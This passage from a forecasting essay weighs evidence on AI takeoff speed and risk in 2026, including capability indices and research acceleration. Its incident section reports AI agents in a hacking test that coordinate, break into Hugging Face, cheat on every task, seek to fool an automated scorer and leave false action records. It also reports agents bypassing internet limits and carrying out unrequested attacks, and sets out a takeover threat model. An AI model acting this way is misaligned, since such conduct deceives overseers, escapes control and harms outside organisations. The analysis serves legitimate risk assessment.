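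Forecasters who used this measure have had trouble scoring themselves. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with 60% of her probability between 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She was probably right, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her entire 15-to-40-hour range for December.

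These errors are too large for us to tell whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. The steady and accelerating curves compared earlier differ by a factor of 1.3 after one year and 6.5 after two, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. The evidence against the old seven-month doubling is much stronger. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days produces 22 times as much growth as one of 196 days, a difference that is hard to explain by measurement error alone.

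In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that AI does worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

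The tests of judgement may matter more for forecasting takeoff than longer programming tasks, because they come closer to measuring the research taste that the AI Futures Model depends on. A software-only takeoff becomes less likely if AI keeps improving on tasks with answers that people can check quickly but stalls on other tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can test rival forecasts for only a short time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists Claude 2 at 35% in July 2023 and Grok 4 at 87% in July 2025. Guessing scores 25%, so in two years AI scores rose from slightly above chance to near the maximum. After that, a forecaster who expects steady progress and one who expects explosive progress both predict a score near 100%.

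Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, get round this by stitching many benchmarks together, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If some models have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark, their scores show how much harder the second one is. The index can then compare models that never took the same test. The usual formula for this is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

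where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

On an invented benchmark with *b* = 140 and *a* = 0.2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% as ability rises from 120 to 160 in steps of 10. Someone who followed only this benchmark would see progress speed up and then slow down, even though ability rose steadily. The benchmark is most useful between abilities of 130 and 150, a range that AI would cross in about 17 months at 14 points a year.

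The ECI also has a problem of scale, since it has no natural unit that would make each point represent the same amount of progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A steady rise of 14 ECI points a year therefore corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months. Forecasters who cite both trends are partly counting the same evidence twice.

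### One acceleration, several explanations

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight types of curve describe progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each type of curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

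Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. WeirdML also had only a year of data from before reasoning models, which could have been too little to show a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

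One acceleration followed by steady growth therefore fits several views, which differ on whether the rate will rise again. Kokotajlo can attribute the acceleration to a one-off gain from reinforcement learning and still expect a fast takeoff later. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it because their argument allows for rapid gains in capability, especially on tasks with checkable answers. Someone who thinks AI is already speeding up its own development can see it as the start of a steeper curve.

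There are some signs that progress has sped up. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the record rose by about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the trend since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's findings.

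This is modest evidence of a further acceleration. Steady growth at 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 167 or 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 is roughly half a year ahead of the trend. But a record-holder's score is likely to have come out high partly by chance. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better error estimates, which should make such gaps easier to judge. Two or three more models this far above the trend would be much stronger evidence.

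Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It has no pass mark and should saturate less abruptly than an exam. But a base model has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so this measure would miss the change that seems to have caused the last acceleration.

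### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automating more of AI research doesn't necessarily make AI improve faster, so forecasters need to measure the two separately. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long and research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

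A randomised trial measures the speed-up more directly. METR randomly chose the tasks on which experienced developers could use early-2025 AI tools. The tools slowed them down by 19%, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes. The trial was a useful check on people's impressions, but it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. If a trial takes a year and AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the tools tested are three doublings out of date by the end.

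Staff surveys are quicker but less reliable. METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report concluded that the company's survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such effects poorly. Anthropic's staff have since given much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

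Even if that figure is right, Anthropic's progress would be much less than 12 times as fast. A 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace if the other 45% took as long as before. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. One reader of Thomas Kwa's post on the subject observed that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make a larger share of them good.

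OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used a better question, asking staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as good as a full team without agents, each remaining person is worth 1.67 people without them. That is far below 12, and the effect on research as a whole would be smaller, since computing power matters too.

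### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

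Its main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's unreleased models continue along a steeper line, which makes it hard to maintain that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then grew at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

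METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

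Naam offers two other explanations. The first is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and a company that follows others can reuse their discoveries. The second comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since Anthropic can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The catching-up explanation will soon be easier to test because Anthropic now holds the ECI record. If it keeps improving at double its old rate while in the lead, catching up won't explain the continued gains.

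A doubled pace does not prove that there is a self-reinforcing loop. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, the rate should still be rising. Earlier in the year, Anthropic estimated that its rate had increased about 1.7 times. The later estimate of 1.9 is consistent with a rising rate, but the difference is well within the uncertainty interval, so a single change in October 2025 followed by steady growth remains possible. If the rate reached four times its old value by the end of 2027, a single change would be a poor explanation.

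The assessment surprised people who had made forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### Success on real research tasks

In September, Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that AI's success on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. OpenAI has since published a longer series, which provides the first two rows of this table. The other two rows come from fitting a METR-style curve to those figures, treating the groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks.

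| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. This calculation is rough because it extends the curve well below the lengths in the data, but the final 80% horizon is close to Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes. He estimates 9 minutes for Google. AI is therefore succeeding much more often on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

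Naam compares these figures with estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons, and finds that the estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, while someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months. A growing gap would weaken fast-takeoff forecasts more, and Naam finds that the gap measured at 80% success is growing.

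The results also vary by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Staff may also have changed which tasks they give agents. If those tasks are now harder, AI has improved by more than the table indicates.

Reliability matters a great deal for a takeoff without human help. An AI that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 11% of the time. When people can easily check results, an AI that succeeds half the time may still speed them up considerably. So it is possible that Anthropic doubled its pace while fully automated research remained some way off.

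### Revenue, use and productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, whatever it can do. Revenue, which measures what customers will pay for AI, is growing faster each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the leading companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026.

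Much of this acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed.

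Revenue is still a good test of slow adoption, because its growth cannot continue for long without changing the economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, about a thousandth of world output. If that revenue grew 4.7-fold a year, it would reach $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of today's world economy, in three years, or in four years if it grew 3.2-fold. By about 2030, either growth will have slowed sharply, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies, or AI will be one of the largest industries in the world.

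Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures of how intensively people use AI, so the rise in near-daily use counts slightly against them. Falling prices provide a clearer test of their view, because if AI becomes very cheap and companies still take decades to reorganise around it, cost was not what held them back.

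Productivity figures cannot yet be used to tell which view is right, because Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect little effect for now. Even a real effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth. Americans used generative AI for 0.5–3.5% of their working hours in August 2024. If they got 50% more done in those hours, total output would rise by 0.25–1.75%. If those hours then doubled over a year or more, output would rise by the same amount again.

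### Latest readings, December 2026

| Indicator | If AI speeds up its own development | If progress jumped once and is now steady | If adoption is slow | Latest reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doublings keep getting shorter | A doubling about every four months | Compatible with either | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Too uncertain to separate the views |
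| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yearly gains keep growing | About 14 points a year | Compatible with either | Record of 174, above the trend | Slightly favours acceleration |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Growth rate keeps rising | Growth rate rises once | Compatible with either | 1.9 times the old rate | Anthropic has sped up, possibly just once |
| Agents on real research tasks | Long tasks soon become reliable | Reliability improves steadily | Reliability lags far behind benchmarks | 46% success at 2–4 hours; 80% only at about 16 minutes | Rapid gains, but reliability favours the slow view |
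| Open-ended judgement | AI soon matches experts | AI improves gradually | People stay ahead for years | METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Slightly favours the slow view |
| AI revenue | Rapid growth until AI is a large part of the economy | Rapid growth for some years | Growth slows while AI is still a small part | Eightfold annualised growth in early 2026 | Open until about 2030 |
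| Productivity | Little effect until late | A gradual rise | Little effect for years | No clear effect | Does not separate the views |

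## Incidents and capability tests as evidence about risk

A company could double its pace of research with AI systems that always stay within their instructions, so measuring speed is not enough to assess danger. Short of a catastrophe, evidence about danger comes from accidents with real systems and from tests for dangerous abilities, and there was plenty of both in 2026.

### What each view predicts

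If danger builds gradually, we should expect small failures first, growing as AI becomes more capable, and we should expect developers and governments to respond to them. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative version, society also recovers a little less fully after each failure. Someone who expects a sudden takeover, as Yudkowsky does, expects few warnings, because an AI that is concealing something has reason not to act until it can conceal everything. Warnings that do appear may mislead, since developers could train away the misbehaviour they can see and leave the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect failures, but think ordinary engineering and law can contain them.

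| View of the risk | Expected before any catastrophe | What would embarrass the view |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Many small failures that grow with ability and lead to corrections | A disaster with no smaller precedent, or failures that stop growing while ability keeps rising |
| Sudden | Few warnings, or misleading ones | Years of ever larger failures, all caught early, by AIs that already do most AI research |
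| Normal technology | Failures that engineers, courts and regulators contain | The same kind of failure returning on a larger scale after repeated repairs |

All three views allow for an incident in which AI agents misbehave, do limited damage and get caught. Its value as evidence depends on how likely the holders of each view thought it was, and they have to state that beforehand. Suppose holders of the gradual view had given such an incident a 90% chance by the end of 2026, and holders of the sudden view 45%. The incident would then favour the gradual view by 2 to 1. If both sides wait until afterwards to give a probability, each can claim to have thought it 90% likely, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1.

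Few people gave probabilities in advance. The 22 sceptics and concerned participants who debated AI risk in 2023 did so for dozens of events by 2030, and superforecasters did so for the questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk, so nobody can calculate how much the events of 2026 support or weaken their view.

### The attack on Hugging Face

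Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skill, and OpenAI had intended each to work alone. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

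Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra described how about 1,200 agents had found ways to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had previously assumed that a few agents had broken out separately.

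Cotra had also assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they did not need to, because within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer to help them fool it.

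Two other findings bear on the agents' motives. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, often under pressure from the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded action differed from the one the agent had taken. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing a record afterwards, but their evidence ends on 13 July.

### Two readings of the attack

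Researchers who worry about misalignment had long predicted that AIs would deceive the people checking them and gain unauthorized access, and the July agents did both. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent cheating on a single test. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from that kind of case to a full AI takeover. In the takeover she has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to the agents, and governments and armies come to depend on them.

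"More than halfway" is hard to test because nobody has a scale for the distance, but her forecast about the first step is easier to test. At the end of August, she wrote that the best agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months, or by the end of February 2027. One reader thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, and she added an explanation after readers asked questions.

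The opposing reading is that OpenAI ran a badly isolated test. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* asked why the machines had any connection to the internet. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. OpenAI had also told them to hack, although not to hack Hugging Face. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to join in, according to an excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on LessWrong.

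Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them cooperated to deceive a scorer. That they were only trying to pass a test isn't very reassuring, since the AI in Bostrom's paperclip example also has a harmless goal. The record fits his argument less well on self-preservation. Several agents that volunteered for the group's experiments ended their own runs early, which is odd if such systems resist being switched off. They may have prioritized the group's success over their own survival. In that case, the relevant danger is a group of agents that protects its project, which tests of single agents could miss.

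Knowing the cause of the behaviour would help to decide between the readings. Narayanan and Kapoor's view gains support if one faulty training run produced the behaviour and a repair removes it for good, but becomes harder to defend if the behaviour returns in models that developers have trained differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* reports that METR wants outsiders to study the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so six days was probably too short to find the cause, though it was long enough to establish what the agents did.

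Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

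### Similar incidents and a British test

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Similar failures at two companies make it less likely that something peculiar to OpenAI's training caused them. They are weaker evidence that failures are becoming more common, because companies are running more tests of hacking skill, which gives agents more chances to get outside the test environment. Anthropic may also have searched its old records because of what happened at OpenAI, in which case the cluster of disclosures in July partly reflects when people looked for failures.

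Repeating a test under the same conditions avoids this difficulty because it gives a rate. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested it in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

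The rate of completed attacks rose 4.6-fold from Sol to Astra, two models from the same company, as a gradual view predicts. But completing an attack depends on both willingness and skill. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the whole increase would come from skill. The distinction matters because safety training might reduce willingness without reducing the skill that customers pay for. Publishing the number of attempts as well as successes would separate the two explanations.

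The result can also be read two ways for released products. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so someone who holds the normal-technology view can say that the safeguard worked. However, that safeguard was designed for harmful requests from users, and no user asked for the attack in this test.

### What the pauses show

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly made corrections. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

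On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training of its most capable models and their use of tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

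Holding back a flagship product is expensive, so these measures were more than symbolic. They fit both the gradual view and the normal-technology view. The escape on 20 September counts somewhat against the normal-technology view because it came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. But so far the same kind of failure has recurred on a much smaller scale, with one agent contacting a chatbot rather than 700 agents attacking a company, and OpenAI caught it.

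These incidents also count slightly against the sudden view. The agents left a great deal of evidence behind, and several months of visible, clumsy misbehaviour is more warning than that view led people to expect. Yudkowsky could reply that only weak deceivers get caught. Cotra notes that the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and took little care to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. She is therefore unsure whether there will be another warning this clear.

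If she is right, a quiet 2027 would be hard to interpret. The repairs might have worked, the agents might have become better at hiding, or developers might have paused the riskiest work. To tell these apart, an evaluator could plant hidden operations inside a company and measure how many its staff find. If staff kept finding nearly all of them as the models improved, a quiet year would be much better evidence of safety.

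### Old questions and the present record

In 2022 and 2023, forecasters answered three questions about events of this general kind. A fourth question, about deception, comes closest to the July attack. The table compares the wording of the questions with the record up to early October 2026.

| Event | Status | Main obstacle to a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator concludes that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Open | The evaluator has to find all three abilities |
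| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | Arguable | Whether containing agents or pausing a model counts as disabling it |
| AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country | Open | The 2026 intrusions were a different kind of event |
| An inquiry finds that an AI may have deceived its developers | Probably met | Who has to conduct the inquiry |

The careful version of the question about replication and shutdown is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. Realistic simulations count. If evaluators disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

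METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 comes closest to such a finding. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, agents could secretly start small operations of their own, but these did not survive a thorough investigation. The agents therefore fell short on the third ability. The July attack does not settle the question either, because the agents were pursuing a test score and nobody reported them surviving a determined attempt to remove them.

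Suppose the sceptics and the concerned group had spread their median forecasts of 1% and 25% evenly from May 2023 to the end of 2030. Reaching October 2026 without a finding would then favour the sceptics by only about 1.1 to 1, and by even less if the concerned group expected most of the danger in the later years.

The wording could also miss the event that now worries Cotra most, a hidden operation running on an AI company's own computers. A judge might call those computers a controlled environment and resolve the question "no" despite a serious loss of control.

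**A costly shutdown.** This question came from an interview in which an expert imagined conflicts that would cause developers to shut down an AI. McCaslin and colleagues' version asks whether developers will attempt to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it shows any of seven kinds of behaviour, including hacking on its own initiative and evading its developers' attempts to restrict it. The deadline is 2050. The version for the sceptics and the concerned group raises the minimum cost to $10 million and brings the deadline forward to 2030.

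The July attack meets the condition on behaviour, unless a judge thinks that agents in a hacking test cannot hack on their own initiative. The cost is hardly in doubt, since McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing AI, in 2017. The dispute is over what counts as trying to "disable" an AI system. OpenAI contained the July agents and stopped the September training run, but it did not retire the underlying models. A literal reader could count either step, while someone guided by the original interview would probably require the company to give up the model itself.

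A "yes" would favour the concerned group by 6 to 1, because its median forecast was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%. The median concerned participant had said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 25% to 30%, and the median sceptic had said it would raise theirs from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Those answers may have been about different events. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will imagine mostly harmless "yes" outcomes that meet the rules only on a technicality, while someone who fears AI will picture a system fighting its operators. The pauses of 2026 fall between the two, so neither group has clearly committed to a particular reaction to them.

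**Loss of basic freedoms.** This question would resolve "yes" if AI systems did any of five things by 2030: freeze assets, block votes, restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months, cut more than 10% of people off from all or part of the internet for three months, or legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

Some of these thresholds are much closer to existing levels of restriction than others. McCaslin and colleagues note that the US list of people barred from flying had 81,000 names in 2016. It would have to be more than 100 times as long to restrict 3% of Americans. But UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 for reasons linked to suspected crime. If each account belonged to a different person, the freezes affected more than 1% of the population, which is the threshold for frozen assets. However, the freezes would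 have to last a year to count.

The question could therefore resolve "yes" if a country let AI run its fraud checks, even if no AI sought power. The expert who suggested the question had in mind significant harm and an inadequate response, but the final wording requires neither. A "yes" based on fraud checks would fit the ordinary harms that Narayanan and Kapoor expect at least as well as it would fit a loss of control.

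**Deception.** McCaslin and colleagues also asked whether, by 2030, an unintended action by a leading company's AI would lead to an inquiry that finds the AI acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers. Concealment counts as deception, and the false records in the July transcripts seem to meet that standard easily. The rules require an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator. METR is none of these, though its staff investigated at OpenAI's offices with OpenAI's permission. A public report of deceptive behaviour from a top AI company would also be enough.

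The sceptics gave a 20% chance that AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, while the concerned group gave 10%. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's proof, that result will favour the sceptics by 2 to 1. If the shutdown question also resolves "yes", the two results together would favour the concerned group by 3 to 1, assuming they are independent.

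### Whether anyone changed their mind

Cotra has published the clearest change of view. She called the attack far more severe than she had expected and listed five things she had got wrong. But she gave no probability of catastrophe for either before or after the attack, so the size of the change is unknown. One reader replied that nothing about the attack was surprising. Neither had published a forecast of such an attack, so we can't check which of them had understood the systems better.

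It is unclear whether the sceptics of 2023 have changed their estimates. One of the largest revisions they promised, from 0.1% to 1%, depends on the finding about replication and shutdown, so it is not yet due.

People may not revise their estimates as they said they would, even when the event they were asked about happens. The median concerned participant expected a US testing requirement to make no difference to their estimate, yet the public and political reaction to AI in the spring of 2023 led three members of that group to lower theirs, one of them from 60% to 30%. People can be poor judges of what will persuade them, and they may react more strongly to an event they live through than to a one-line description of it.

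A short survey of the same 22 people would now be more useful than another argument about what the July attack means. They could give their current estimate of the risk and say whether they think the shutdown question has resolved. They could also say what they would conclude if a test in early 2027 showed that agents can keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, as Cotra expects, and what they would conclude if it showed that agents can't.
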